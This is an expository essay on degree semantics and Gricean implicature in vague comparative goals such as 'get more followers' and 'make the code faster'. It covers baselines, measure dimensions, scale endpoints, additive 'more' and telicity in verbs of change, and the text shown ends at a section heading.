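# Degree semantics and implicature in comparative goal phrases

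## The parts of a goal such as "more followers"

A comparative goal phrase is a request, wish or instruction whose content is a comparative, such as "get more followers" or "make the code faster". People often set goals this way and rarely say how much more or how much faster they mean. Two branches of linguistics help explain what someone is asking for with such a phrase. Degree semantics analyses the literal meaning of words like "more" and "faster" in terms of amounts. Pragmatics studies what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning. Its main tool here is implicature, the philosopher Grice's term in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) for something a speaker conveys without saying it. According to Kennedy, in *Modes of Comparison*, all languages have expressions for properties that come in amounts, and constructions dedicated to comparing them.

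Suppose the owner of a social network account with 1,240 followers asks a marketing intern or a language model agent to "get more followers". If the account has 1,241 followers a month later, the owner will probably feel that nothing has happened. Most owners would be pleased with 1,500. Ten million would be startling, and the owner might ask how much it cost and whether the new followers are real people. Yet the account has more followers in all three cases, so the owner's different reactions must come from something other than the bare meaning of "more".

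### The literal content

"Fast", "tall", "clean" and "many" are gradable expressions, words for properties that come in amounts. In a survey of the field, Solt (2014), in *Measurement scales in natural language*, defines a scale as a set of degrees together with an ordering of them and a dimension, such as height or cost, along which they measure things. A degree is a point on the scale. What ties the scale to the world is a measure function, which maps each thing to its degree: give the height function Anna, and it returns Anna's height. Solt's opening example is "Anna is 3 cm taller than Zoe", which is true if

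height(Anna) ≥ height(Zoe) + 3 cm.

The same analysis applies to "more". Many linguists split the "more" of "Chicago has more residents than Austin" into "many" plus the comparative ending "-er", so that "more" is to "many" as "taller" is to "tall". Here the measure function maps a group of people to a number by counting them.

Goals add a complication, because "get more followers" most naturally compares one account with itself at two different times. The measure function therefore needs a time as well as a thing to measure. The literal content of the owner's request then comes out as

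followers(account, later) = followers(account, now) + d, for some d > 0.

The baseline is the degree from which the comparative measures the difference, here the current 1,240 followers. The differential, d, is the size of that difference. The formula is true for any positive d, whether the account reaches 1,241 followers (d = 1), 1,500 (d = 260) or ten million (d = 9,998,760).

Naming a number would have made the owner only partly safer. *Comparatives and Their Kin* (Morzycki 2013), a textbook treatment, handles "three inches taller" by giving the comparative an extra slot for the differential, the amount of the difference. The sentence is then true if the taller person's height minus the other's is *at least* three inches. If "get 260 more followers" works the same way, reaching ten million still literally meets the goal. On this analysis, stating an amount raises the minimum from 1,241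 followers to 1,500 but sets no maximum.

As Solt explains, a bare comparative such as "taller" requires only that heights have an order. "695 feet taller" also requires meaningful distances between points on the scale, and "twice as tall" requires a true zero as well. So the owner can ask for more followers without having thought about amounts, and people can sensibly ask for a more beautiful garden even though beauty has no unit.

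The comparative also doesn't need a threshold. The plain adjective does, because a thing must reach a certain degree to count as "tall" or "expensive" in a context. *Polar Opposition and the Ontology of ‘Degrees’* (Kennedy 2001) uses the Mars Pathfinder mission to show how thresholds vary. The mission was expensive compared with nails, dog food and a used Volvo, but cheap compared with other interplanetary missions. The things that set the threshold are called the comparison class. "Many followers" depends on one too, since 1,500 may be many for a village bakery and few for a pop star. But an account that goes from 1,240 to 1,500 has more followers even if 1,500 doesn't count as many. Comparatives usually work this way, though Morzycki lists exceptions such as "sweeter", which does seem to imply, when said of a cough syrup, that the syrup is sweet.

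### Why "more" is different from "as many as possible"

An assistant that drives the number of followers as high as it will go has replaced the owner's request with "get as many followers as possible", which has different truth conditions. A strictly literal assistant could stop at 1,241, so the ten-million outcome does not come from taking the owner too literally.

In the analysis Morzycki sets out, "Floyd is the tallest" is true if Floyd's height exceeds that of everyone else in the relevant group, whereas "Floyd is taller than Clyde" involves only Floyd's and Clyde's heights. A maximizing reading of the follower request resembles the superlative because it compares the outcome with every other outcome the assistant could have brought about. On that reading, 1,500 followers is a failure if 1,501 was attainable, while on the literal reading it is a success whatever else was possible. An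 assistant who reaches the highest attainable number has also got more followers, provided any gain was possible, but getting more followers doesn't imply getting the most. Someone who argues from "the owner asked for more" to "the owner asked for the maximum" has therefore added a premise.

### An analysis without degrees

Some semanticists analyze comparatives without degrees. Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, treats "tall" as a word that sorts a comparison class into the tall, the not tall and the undecided. "Jude is taller than Leo" is then true if Jude counts as tall and Leo as not tall in some comparison class. Klein also objected that the usual definition of a degree is circular, because defining Bill's degree of height as the set of everyone neither taller nor shorter than Bill already uses "taller".

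The degree-free idea fits some languages rather well. In Motu, a language of Papua New Guinea, speakers express "Mary is taller than Frank" with a sentence like "Mary is tall, but Frank is short". Bochnak (2015), in *The Degree Semantics Parameter and cross-linguistic variation*, argues that Washo, a Native American language, systematically lacks the grammar that English uses to handle degrees. A later paper, *Gradable predicates as universally degreeless* (2021), goes further and defends the view that gradable words do not themselves introduce degrees in any language. Kennedy objects that degree-free accounts cannot explain why "Alice is shorter than Carmen is tall" sounds wrong. The dispute is still open, but degrees are more practical for analyzing goals because the difficulty is about the *size* of a change, which d represents in the formula. A degree-free account can also express "260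 more", but only if a scale is added to it.

### What context has to fill in

The formula has places for things that the owner never mentioned, and context must supply them.

The quantity is the easiest part to identify in this example, because the noun "followers" specifies what the assistant should count. "Make the account better" would not specify even the quantity.

The baseline is hard to identify because the owner used no than-phrase. The obvious candidate is the current figure of 1,240, but an owner who has just complained about a competitor with 3,000 followers may mean more than the competitor has, in which case 1,500 falls short.

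The phrase "more followers" specifies only that the differential d is greater than 0. Other wordings may help a little, since verbs of change such as "widen" and "cool" include measures of change in their meanings, and some scales, unlike the number of followers, have an end point that can serve as a target.

The word "more" is also ambiguous. When Oliver Twist says "Please sir, I want some more", he is asking for gruel in addition to what he has had, not for a bigger helping than the last one. *Additivity in the Domain of Eventualities* uses the line to distinguish this additive "more" from the comparative one. If John interviewed three students yesterday and "more" today, the comparative reading requires at least four today, while one or two extra students are enough for the additive reading.

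For the follower request, the two readings usually agree, but they can differ. If 60 people start following the account during the month and 100 leave, the assistant has got more followers in Oliver's sense, because 60 are new. But the account now has 1,200 followers, 40 fewer than it started with, so the assistant has failed on the comparative reading. An owner who cares about the total will want the comparative reading, which is the one the formula above expresses.

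### Grice's maxims

Listeners fill gaps like these constantly and mostly without noticing. Grice explained how they do it by treating conversation as a kind of joint work. The participants share some purpose, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the exchange. This is the cooperative principle. More specific maxims come under it:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
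- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if they thought it was shut, so the driver can infer that it is open, or at least may be.

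The same expectations apply to the follower request. The owner gave no figure, so by the maxim of quantity the assistant may suppose that none was needed, perhaps because a sensible person could work out roughly how many would be enough. By the maxim of relation, the request has a purpose, and the owner probably wouldn't have asked for a gain too small to serve it. The maxim of manner explains the wording, since "more" is much shorter than "between two and five hundred more by the end of the month".

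Grice was mainly concerned with statements, and a goal is usually a request. The entry *Implicature* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that under Grice's strict definition a speaker implicates something only by saying that something is the case, so what people convey by giving orders falls outside it, though the two are similar in many important ways. Speaking of the implicatures of "get more followers" therefore stretches the term, but in a direction Grice asked for. In his paper, he describes his focus on exchanging information as too narrow and calls for a version that covers directing other people's actions. In one of his examples, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six".

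### "Some", "not all" and the test of cancellation

The best-studied implicature about amounts involves the word "some". When a speaker says "Some athletes smoke", the listener concludes that not all athletes smoke. This does not follow from the literal meaning, because the sentence is also true if every athlete smokes. Roughly, the listener reasons that the speaker could have said "All athletes smoke", which is just as short and more informative. The maxim of quantity would have called for saying this if the speaker believed it. Since the speaker is presumably cooperative and knows the facts, the speaker must believe that the stronger statement is false.

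Linguists call this a scalar implicature, the inference that a stronger statement the speaker could have made is false. The "scale" is a pair of words ranked by strength, with "some" below "all". Solt distinguishes these scales from scales of measurement like height.

One way to tell an implicature from literal meaning is to check whether a speaker can cancel it. According to *Paul Grice* (2005), the biographical entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers can cancel conversational implicatures, but cancelling a logical implication produces a contradiction. "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do" is coherent, so "not all" was an implicature. "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, none do" is a contradiction, because the second sentence denies the literal meaning of the first. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the question was "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", the answer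 "Some athletes smoke" suggests that the speaker does not know about the rest, so the listener can no longer infer "not all" by assuming that the speaker has full knowledge.

This reasoning is known to predict too many implicatures. "13% of all athletes smoke" is also stronger than "Some athletes smoke", but nobody hears the second sentence as a denial of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the outstanding problems of pragmatic theory. The problem is extreme with comparatives. "Get at least two more followers" is stronger than "get more followers", so the reasoning, applied mechanically, leads to the absurd conclusion that an owner who said only "get more followers" wants exactly one new follower.

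Listeners do not reason that way about comparatives. In an example Solt discusses, "John has 3 children" suggests that John does not have four, but "John has more than 3 children" does not suggest that he has no more than four. The reason is disputed. Solt reports a proposal by Fox and Hackl that even counting scales work in language as if they had no gaps, so there is never a next number up for the listener to rule out. Whatever the right explanation, a listener cannot infer an intended amount from "more" simply in the way they infer "not all" from "some".

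The cancellation test also works for goals. The owner can coherently say "Get more followers. Even one would do" or "Get more followers, as many as you possibly can", so the literal meaning includes neither a worthwhile gain nor a ceiling. But if the baseline is 1,240, "Get more followers, but finish the month on 1,240" makes no sense.

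## Which quantity is meant, and from what starting point

An intern can't tell whether they have met a request for "more" without knowing what to measure and what baseline to compare it with. "More followers" makes the quantity fairly clear, "faster code" much less so, and neither phrase states the baseline.

### What "more" can measure

If Al has more coffee than Bill, Al's coffee exceeds Bill's in volume or weight. It isn't enough for Al's coffee to be hotter. Likewise, if Al ran more than Bill, Al ran for longer or went further, and running faster isn't enough. To compare temperatures or speeds, a speaker has to use other words, such as "hotter coffee" or "ran faster". Wellwood (2015), in *On the semantics of comparison across categories*, explains both restrictions with a single condition, which Roger Schwarzschild had proposed for phrases with nouns.

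The condition concerns parts and wholes. Any portion of coffee contains smaller portions of coffee, and a run contains shorter stretches of running. A measure function μ is monotonic if it always gives a part a smaller degree than the whole:

if x is a proper part of y, then μ(x) < μ(y).

A measure is monotonic if any proper part of a thing measures strictly less than the whole. Half of a litre of coffee at 80 °C has half the volume but the same temperature, so volume is monotonic and temperature isn't. "More coffee" can therefore compare volumes but not temperatures. If a part only had to measure no more than the whole, temperature would qualify too. Speed isn't monotonic either, because a part can measure more than the whole. The first ten minutes of a half-hour run, for example, can be faster than the run as a whole.

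The condition requires the order of the degrees to match the order of parts and wholes. "More" sounds wrong where there are no parts to order. "Al has more idea than Bill" is odd, and "Al graduated high school more than Bill did" makes sense only if people graduate repeatedly, because no part of a graduation is itself a graduation. Some goals have the same problem. For example, "Finish the report more" sounds like a request to finish it several times.

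A group of followers has smaller groups as parts. Taking anyone away from a group lowers the count, so the count is monotonic. The followers' average income is not, because a smaller group can have a higher average. An owner who wants richer or more loyal followers therefore has to word the request differently.

Monotonicity doesn't quite single out the count, because the followers' total body weight also rises with every new follower, and nobody would take "more followers" to mean more weight. With plural nouns like "followers", English speakers compare by number, so five small apples are more apples than three enormous ones. The analyses of "John bought more apples" in Li's (2023) *Alternative Comparison in Underspecified Degree Operators* also use the number of apples as the measure.

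The restriction also applies to instructions with verbs. In one of Wellwood's examples, "slept more" can compare how long two people slept but not how fitfully. By the same reasoning, "test the code more" means run more tests or spend more hours testing. A developer who runs fewer but more probing tests hasn't done what the manager literally asked for, though it may be what the manager needed.

### Why "faster" is less clear

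Semanticists disagree about where the measure function comes from. The usual view is that it comes from the adjective, so "hot" maps a thing to its temperature. Wellwood argues that every comparative contains an element, sometimes pronounced "much", that introduces the measure. Nouns, verbs and adjectives then supply only the things to measure: portions of coffee, events of running, states of being hot. On this account, the dimension depends on what kind of thing the speaker is measuring. Speakers cannot compare coffee by duration or runs by volume, because coffee has no duration and a run has no volume.

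A programmer can't tell from either view what "faster code" means. A runner's speed is distance divided by time, but code doesn't cover distance. The person asking could mean its latency (the time from a request to the response), throughput (the number of requests it handles per second) or worst-case time (the longest it takes on any input).

A change can make a program faster by one measure and slower by another. Suppose a server handles requests one at a time and takes 10 milliseconds over each, so it handles 100 a second. If a programmer rewrites it to handle requests in batches of 50, with each batch taking 100 milliseconds, it handles 500 a second, five times as many. But every user now waits at least 100 milliseconds, ten times as long as before. Suppose the programmer instead stores the answers to common requests. This cuts the typical time from 10 milliseconds to 2, but it adds a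 lookup that raises the worst-case time, for the rarest requests, to 15.

We can't say whether a programmer has made code faster until someone picks a dimension, such as throughput or latency, or decides how to trade one against another. Kennedy and McNally point out in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* that comparisons across dimensions generally sound wrong. "He is as wide as he is tall" works because width and height are both lengths, but "he is as wide as he is punctual" does not. "The server gained more throughput than it lost in latency" has the same problem unless the speaker has in mind some way to convert one into the other.

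The purpose of the code usually helps identify which quantity is meant. If a person is waiting for the response, the natural reading is latency. For a job that processes a million records overnight, it is throughput, and for software that controls a car's brakes, it is the worst case.

Some comparatives leave the dimension even more open, and listeners may then expect improvement on several dimensions at once. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012) include an example in which a company describes its packaging as "Greener than our previous packaging". The new packaging weighs 15% less, but it isn't recyclable and the company hasn't improved it in any other material respect. The FTC considers the claim deceptive because reasonable consumers would probably think that other significant environmental aspects had improved too. This is the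 agency's judgement of how consumers read such claims, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, but it seems right for goals as well. Someone who asks for a "better" website and gets the old one with a quicker checkout has received an improvement, but probably expected other things to improve too.

### Scales with and without an end

Once the dimension is clear, it helps to know whether the scale has an end, because only some improvements can be finished. In Kennedy and McNally's terms, a closed scale has both a minimum and a maximum degree, and a totally open scale has neither. A scale can also be closed at one end only.

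Words such as "completely", "fully" and "100%" can be used to test whether a scale has a maximum, because they pick out the top of the scale and sound odd when there isn't one. A room can be 100% full, but "Her brother is completely tall" is strange. Pairs of opposites use the same scale in reverse order, so testing both words shows whether the scale has an endpoint in each direction. "Completely safe" is fine and "completely dangerous" is odd, which suggests that safety has a maximum and danger doesn't. "Full" and "empty" both pass, so their scale is closed at both ends.

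The test needs some care because "completely" and "totally" can also mean something like "very". One person can be totally intrigued by bowling while another is even more intrigued. Kennedy and McNally separate the two uses by asking whether a higher degree is possible. Saying that a line is totally straight but could be made straighter is a contradiction.

The ends of a scale in this sense can also differ from physical limits. Nothing can be shorter than zero centimetres, yet "completely short" sounds as odd as "completely long", so the scale counts as open at both ends. Similarly, a web page can't respond in less than zero seconds, but "completely fast" still sounds odd.

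Applying the test to some common goals gives the following results.

| Goal | Test | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| A longer report | "completely long" is odd | none |
| More followers | "completely many" is odd | none |
| Faster code | "completely fast" is odd | none |
| A louder alarm | "completely loud" is odd | none |
| A quieter office | "completely quiet" is fine | no noise |
| Cleaner data | "completely clean" is fine | no errors or clutter left |
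| A more accurate transcript | "completely accurate" is fine | no mistakes left |

Kennedy and McNally classify "long" as open-scale, and they draw on earlier work that treats a thing as clean only if it is maximally clean. They list "accurate" as the opposite of "inaccurate" without classifying it, but it passes their tests for having a maximum degree. For example, "The transcript is completely accurate, though you could make it more accurate" is a contradiction.

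A request for cleaner data can be met without making the data completely clean. If a dataset had 400 errors and now has 300, it is cleaner, although it isn't clean. The end point of the scale, zero errors, is still a natural target for the listener. The end point matters more with verbs such as "clean" and "empty", where it can determine the amount of change.

People also apply the endpoint of a scale loosely. Someone may call a large theatre empty when a handful of people have turned up. Kennedy and McNally suggest that the statement might be strictly false but close enough to the truth for the conversation, or that the speaker might be using a coarse scale, on which a nearly empty theatre and an empty one get the same degree. Linguists call the fineness of a scale's divisions granularity. A marketing team might accept a mailing list as clean with ten bad addresses in it, but a hospital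 would have to be stricter about ten wrong entries in its list of drug allergies.

### The missing than-phrase

"Get more followers" and "make it faster" have no than-phrase, so the listener has to find a baseline elsewhere. Li describes a simple analysis of such incomplete comparatives that treats the missing phrase like a silent pronoun. Just as "it" can refer to an object that is obvious from the conversation, the silent pronoun refers to an obvious degree.

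Li's own proposal is stricter. A comparative compares two things of the same type, such as two people or two times, and the baseline must be the degree of one of them on the relevant dimension. For example, "John bought more apples" sounds odd after "Mary didn't buy those three apples", even though the number three has just come up. According to Li, three can't be the baseline because it isn't the number of apples Mary bought. If that is right, listeners should take a figure from the conversation as the baseline only when it belongs to something the speaker could be comparing with.

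Many baselines are still possible. In Li's examples, the baseline can come from another person ("Mary is six feet tall. Today I finally met a taller woman") or from a different action by the same person ("John criticized five books. He praised more"). It can also come from the gap between belief and fact, as when someone looks at a 20-foot boat and says "I thought it was longer".

For a goal, the obvious candidates include earlier states of the same thing. Suppose a shop's web page takes 800 milliseconds to load, and the shopkeeper says "make it faster". The baseline could be:

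- **the present state**, 800 milliseconds;
- **a past state**, such as the 600 milliseconds the page took before a redesign that the shopkeeper keeps complaining about;
- **a rival**, such as a competing shop whose page loads in 500 milliseconds;
- **an expectation**, such as the 400 milliseconds that the web designer promised.

If the page now loads in 550 milliseconds, it is faster than it was yesterday and before the redesign, but slower than the competitor's page and slower than the designer promised. Without other evidence, the present state is probably the best guess at the starting point, because "make" and "get" describe a change from how things are. But someone who has listened to a month of complaints about the redesign has good reason to aim for less than 600 milliseconds.

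These baselines also differ in whether they can change. The page's loading time on the day of the request is fixed, but a competitor can improve. One of the FTC's examples is a company that advertises packaging with "less waste than the leading national brand" several years after making the change. The FTC advises the company to have evidence that the comparison remains accurate. Similarly, an intern who overtakes a rival account in May can fall behind it in June without losing any followers.

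A quantity can be expected to change even if nobody does anything. Suppose the account with 1,240 followers has been gaining 40 a month for years. If the intern takes the month off, it will still reach 1,280. The owner would hardly consider this a success, since it would have happened without the request. The more sensible baseline here is the 1,280 followers the owner could already expect.

A comparison can be ambiguous even when it states an amount. The FTC considers an advertisement for glass bathroom tiles with "20% more recycled content". Depending on the context, this could mean more than the company's previous tiles or more than its competitors' tiles. Suppose the previous tiles were 30% recycled, the competitors' are 40% and the new ones are 36%. The new tiles then have exactly 20% more recycled content than the previous ones, but less than the competitors'. The FTC advises the company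 to have evidence for both interpretations or make the basis of the comparison clear.

Someone carrying out a request can similarly aim for a result that satisfies every plausible baseline or ask which one the speaker meant. Asking usually takes less effort. Loading the shop's page in 390 milliseconds would satisfy all four baselines, but it might require new servers that the shopkeeper never intended to buy.

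Advertising researchers have studied how people fill in a missing standard of comparison, because claims such as "lasts longer" or "cleans better" let consumers supply a flattering comparison that the company never made. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that highly involved consumers were likely to draw invalid inferences from incomplete comparisons while processing an advertisement. The researcher's questions might prompt less involved consumers to complete the comparison afterwards, which made it look as though the advertisement had deceived them too.

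Close attention therefore didn't protect people from incomplete comparisons. It did help with inconspicuous qualifications; in Johar's second experiment, advertisements containing them deceived only the less involved consumers. This makes sense, because a reader can find small print by looking harder, but even an attentive reader has to invent a missing than-phrase to make sense of the sentence.

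The result about less involved consumers is also a reason to be careful when interpreting people's answers about what they meant. An owner who had no particular baseline in mind may come up with one when the intern asks "more than what?" The answer still gives the intern something to aim for, but it is poor evidence of what the owner originally had in mind.

### New followers or a higher total

The additive "more" in Oliver Twist's request also affects the starting point. In the earlier example, 60 people start following the account in a month and 100 leave, so the total falls from 1,240 to 1,200.

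Li derives the additive reading from the comparative one with a small change. Suppose Mary bought three apples and then John bought more. On the comparative reading, John's apples outnumber Mary's. On the additive reading, the apples that John and Mary bought together outnumber the apples that Mary bought alone. Applied to the account, the two readings come out as:

- **Comparative:** the followers at the end outnumber the followers at the start. This is false, because 1,200 is less than 1,240.
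- **Additive:** the original followers and the new ones together outnumber the original followers. This is true, because 1,300 is more than 1,240.

The sum in the additive reading includes the 100 people who left. One new follower is enough to make that reading true, no matter how many people leave. An intern paid according to it would have no reason to care if every existing follower left.

The ambiguity remains even when the owner gives a number. Li reviews accounts of additive "more" by Greenberg and Thomas in which the "two" in "John bought two more apples" measures only the new purchase. "Get 60 more followers" would then mean finding 60 new people, which the intern has done. On the comparative reading, the total has to reach 1,300, so with 100 people leaving, the intern needs 160 new followers.

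English uses "more" for both comparison and addition, but some other languages have separate words. German uses "mehr" for comparison and "noch" for addition, as in "noch einen Schnaps" (another schnapps). Vietnamese speakers also separate the two meanings. Romanian "mai" covers both and can also mean "still". According to Li, no language in Thomas's survey uses one word for both comparison and "still" unless that word also has the additive meaning. This pattern suggests that the meanings are related and that the ambiguity of "more" is not just an accident of English.

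"Faster" has no additive reading. Nobody who asks for faster code is asking for some speed on top of the speed they received earlier.

### "Make it faster" and "make it fast"

A request to make code fast differs from a request to make it faster in where the code has to end up. If speed is the measure function, the two requests literally require:

fast: speed(code, later) ≥ threshold

faster: speed(code, later) > speed(code, now)

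The current speed doesn't appear in the first line, and the threshold doesn't appear in the second. In Kennedy and McNally's analysis, a plain adjective such as "tall" comes with an unpronounced element that links it to a threshold. The comparative has "-er" or "more" in place of that element, so the comparison is with the degree in the than-phrase.

The threshold for "fast" can come from a comparison class. Kennedy and McNally assume that, for typical adjectives of this kind, a thing must exceed some norm or average for the class. But people often care more about what a thing is for. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued that the threshold depends on which differences are significant given someone's interests, and the linguist Lisa Bylinina has described functional standards, which depend on a purpose.

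A script can meet one kind of threshold and miss the other. Suppose a script that compiles sales figures takes two hours, and similar scripts take three. The script is fast for its kind. But if the data arrive at 5:00 and the sales team needs the figures by 6:30, it isn't fast enough. A programmer who hears "make it fast" and considers only similar scripts would conclude that the script needs no work.

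Some adjectives don't depend on context in this way. The threshold for "straight" and "clean" is normally the top of the scale, whereas "open" and "visible" require only some amount above the bottom. Kennedy explains this with a principle he calls Interpretive Economy, which is that people should get as much as they can from the conventional meanings of the words. They therefore use an end point of the word's scale as the threshold if there is a suitable one, and have to rely on context if there isn't, as with "tall" and "fast".

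The difference shows when nothing fits the description. If several partly filled glasses differ in height but none is tall, a listener asked to "pass me the tall one" will pass the tallest. "Pass me the empty one" doesn't work, because no glass is empty. Similarly, a manager with two slow servers can say "use the fast one" and mean the faster of the two, but an assistant told to "use the clean dataset" can't tell which to use if both are full of errors.

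Making something faster doesn't entail making it fast, just as getting more followers doesn't entail having many. Linguists call a phrase evaluative if it conveys that something passes the relevant threshold. "John is tall" is evaluative, but "John is taller than Sue" isn't considered evaluative, because a speaker can coherently add that John isn't tall.

Adjectives with a minimum threshold are an exception. If a designer makes a warning more visible, the warning must then be visible, since any visibility above zero is enough. "Clean", by contrast, has its threshold at the top of its scale, so data that can become cleaner aren't completely clean now and may not be completely clean afterwards either.

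Listeners seem to conclude more from comparatives than the comparatives entail. Brasoveanu and Rett (2017), in *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types*, gave students short stories in which a detective reports, for example, that Martha is stronger than Bertha, and a police chief concludes that Martha is strong. The students rated how justified the chief was on a five-point scale from "not justified at all" to "strongly justified". The analysis covered 42 students who rated adjectives such as "tall" and "strong", and 48 who rated adjectives such as "complete" and "visible".

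When the detective's report was a plain statement, such as "Linda's car is fast", nearly everyone accepted the conclusion that the car is fast. For comparatives, the chance of a "somewhat justified" or "strongly justified" rating in the fitted model was around 40% when the conclusion was about the first person in the comparison, like Martha, and under 20% when it was about the second, like Bertha. Theorists had mostly reported that comparatives don't support either conclusion, so the 40% figure surprised Brasoveanu and Rett.

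Earlier studies of children had similar results. Piaget told children that Edith is fairer than Suzanne and darker than Lili, and asked who has the darkest hair. The answer is Suzanne, but children tended to pick Lili, reasoning that Edith and Suzanne must both be fair and that Edith and Lili must both be dark. In a study by Donaldson, Dick was shorter than Tom but taller than John, and many children decided there must be two Dicks, a tall one and a short one.

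A 1977 study by Higgins found no such difference between the first and second positions. But Higgins asked whether sentences such as "A feather is heavier than a snowflake" sounded right, which depends partly on what people know about feathers. Brasoveanu and Rett asked directly about the inference, so their result is more relevant here.

The experiment suggests that "faster" often implies "fast" without entailing it. This fits Rett's earlier proposal that evaluativity arises as a conversational implicature. It also fits the fact that a speaker can cancel the implication, as in "Make it faster. I know it will never be fast."

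However, the students judged reports, and a request may carry a stronger hint. People often ask for faster code because their current code is too slow for something they want to do. If the programmer knows what that is, the purpose sets a threshold that the word "faster" doesn't. The sales team will benefit if the script finishes in 85 minutes but not if it takes 100, although both are faster than two hours.

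## How verbs of change supply an amount

Many goals use a verb of change instead of a comparative, as in "increase sales", "shorten the queue", "speed up the page" and "lower the heat". With some verbs of change, the listener knows when to stop. Someone told to "straighten the rope" can stop when the rope is straight, but "lengthen the rope" has no obvious stopping point.

In 1979, the linguist David Dowty named verbs of this kind "degree achievements". They describe a change in a property that can vary in amount, and many come from gradable adjectives, as "widen" comes from "wide".

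### The difference value

Most later work builds on an analysis by Hay, Kennedy and Levin in *Scalar Structure Underlies Telicity in "Degree Achievements"* (1999). Kearns (2005), in *Telic Senses of Deadjectival Verbs*, sets out their definition. A verb of change is true of a thing x and an event e if

φ(x)(start of e) + d = φ(x)(end of e).

Here φ is a measure function such as length, and d is the difference value, the amount by which x changes. In "Kim lengthened the rope by five inches", d is five inches. "Kim lengthened the rope" means only that the rope's length at the start plus some amount d equals its length at the end.

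This is nearly the formula for "get more followers", with d as the differential, but the verb adds a baseline. A shopkeeper who says "make it faster" may have a rival's page in mind, but "speed it up" compares the page with itself at the start of the change, which may be later than the request. If the page slows from 800 to 900 milliseconds after the request but before the programmer begins work, getting it down to 850 literally counts as speeding it up, even though the shopkeeper, who remembers 800, will see a slower page.

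Verbs for decreases work in the same way on a reversed scale. A queue that someone has shortened has increased in shortness.

### When a change has a finish

Suppose dripping water lengthens an icicle by 3 centimetres over a morning. If d, the amount of change, can be any positive amount, every part of the change is itself a lengthening, including the first millimetre. If d has to be 3 centimetres, the first millimetre isn't enough, and the event has a natural endpoint when the total reaches 3 centimetres. Linguists call a description with such an endpoint telic and one without it atelic.

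The philosopher Anthony Kenny devised a test of whether "it is V-ing" implies "it has V-ed". An icicle that is lengthening has already lengthened, so "lengthen" alone has no endpoint here, but an icicle that is lengthening by 3 centimetres may not have lengthened by that much yet.

*Telicity Corresponds to Degree of Change*, a set of MIT lecture notes from 2002, applies the test to each way of fixing the value of d. A second test is whether a speaker can cancel the implication that the change was completed by adding "but not completely" or a similar phrase.

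| What settles d | Example | Does "has V-ed" follow? | Can the speaker cancel the finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure phrase | "They are widening the road 5 metres" | no | no |
| The end of a scale | "They are straightening the rope" | no | yes |
| World knowledge | "The tailor is lengthening my pants" | no | yes |
| Nothing | "The traffic is lengthening my commute" | yes | there is no finish to cancel |

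The 1999 paper calls examples like the commute telic, but this is a slip. They are atelic by the paper's own test, and the lecture notes label them as atelic.

A measure phrase such as "5 metres" gives d directly. It measures the change, so a canyon that "widened 30 kilometres" became 30 kilometres wider, not 30 kilometres wide, as Kennedy points out in *The composition of incremental change*. The amount is part of the literal meaning, so "They widened the road 5 metres, but only by 3" is a contradiction. A vaguer phrase such as "a bit" doesn't give the change an endpoint, so soup that is cooling "a bit" has already cooled a bit.

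Kennedy treats the stated amount as exact, whereas Morzycki treats it as a minimum in his analysis of "three inches taller". Zhang and Zhang, in *Comparative morphemes are additive particles*, note that numerals in measurements can have either reading. If an intern is told to "increase the followers by 260" and gains 300, the intern has met the instruction if 260 is a minimum but overshot it if 260 is exact.

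"Straighten" has no number with it, but the scale of straightness has a top, so d can be whatever distance remains to it. That distance depends on where the thing starts, just as emptying an inbox means removing 400 messages if it holds 400 and 50 if it holds 50.

According to Hay, Kennedy and Levin, "They straightened the rope" implicates that the rope became completely straight, because a listener looks for the most informative reading. The speaker can cancel this implicature by adding "but not completely". With "completely" already in the sentence, the denial produces a contradiction, as in "They straightened the rope completely, but the rope isn't completely straight".

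Length has no maximum, but world knowledge can supply an endpoint. A tailor and a customer normally agree on a new length for a pair of pants, whereas a commute lengthened by traffic has no agreed length. The same contrast appears with "lower", because only some objects, such as a blind above a windowsill, have an expected stopping point. "The tailor lengthened my pants, but not completely" is acceptable, so the suggestion that the tailor reached the agreed length is also an implicature.

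Kearns accepts that the tailor's job has a finish but argues that it comes instead from an "action script", the usual sequence of steps in a job. A tailor unpicks the old stitching, pins the cloth in its new position and sews it up again. Halfway through, the pants are not halfway to their new length, and at the end they are not "completely long".

This seems right, and it applies to many ordinary instructions. A technician asked to speed up an old laptop may have a routine of deleting temporary files, removing unused programs, and stopping others from opening at startup. After completing it, the technician has finished speeding up the laptop in one valid sense. But the routine doesn't determine how much faster the laptop should be, and a customer who notices no difference will still complain.

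### Heat, pages and accounts

"Lower the heat" doesn't specify an endpoint, so if Kim is lowering the heat, Kim has already lowered it. Kennedy finds that "raise the volume" goes naturally with "for 15 seconds", while "raise the blinds" goes with "in 5 seconds", because people know that raising blinds is more likely to involve a fixed amount of change. A cook can supply an endpoint by saying "lower the heat until it simmers".

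"Speed up the page" also lacks a finish, because speed has no maximum in the linguistic sense and the shopkeeper gave no figure. "The page is speeding up" implies that it has sped up, but "The programmer is speeding up the page" can be true while the programmer is still reading the code and the page is no faster. Similarly, Kearns notes that John has started heating the soup once the pot is on the stove, even if the soup is still cold. Kearns therefore tests only sentences without an agent.

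"Grow the account" works like "speed up the page". Once the account goes from 1,240 followers to 1,241, it has grown. The owner can set a target by adding "by 260" or "to 1,500", which are equivalent if the account starts at 1,240. If it rises to 1,280 before the intern begins, "by 260" still requires 260 more followers, for a total of 1,540, while "to 1,500" requires only 220 more.

According to Kearns, "increase" and "decrease" only ever mean "become more" and "become less", so they don't specify an endpoint. "The price increased in a month" can't mean that the price took a month to rise to its proper level, only that it went up after a month. "Close", by contrast, does specify an endpoint. A company that promises to narrow its pay gap has kept its promise after the first small reduction, but one that promises to close the gap has to reduce it to zero.

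### Kennedy and Levin's measure of change

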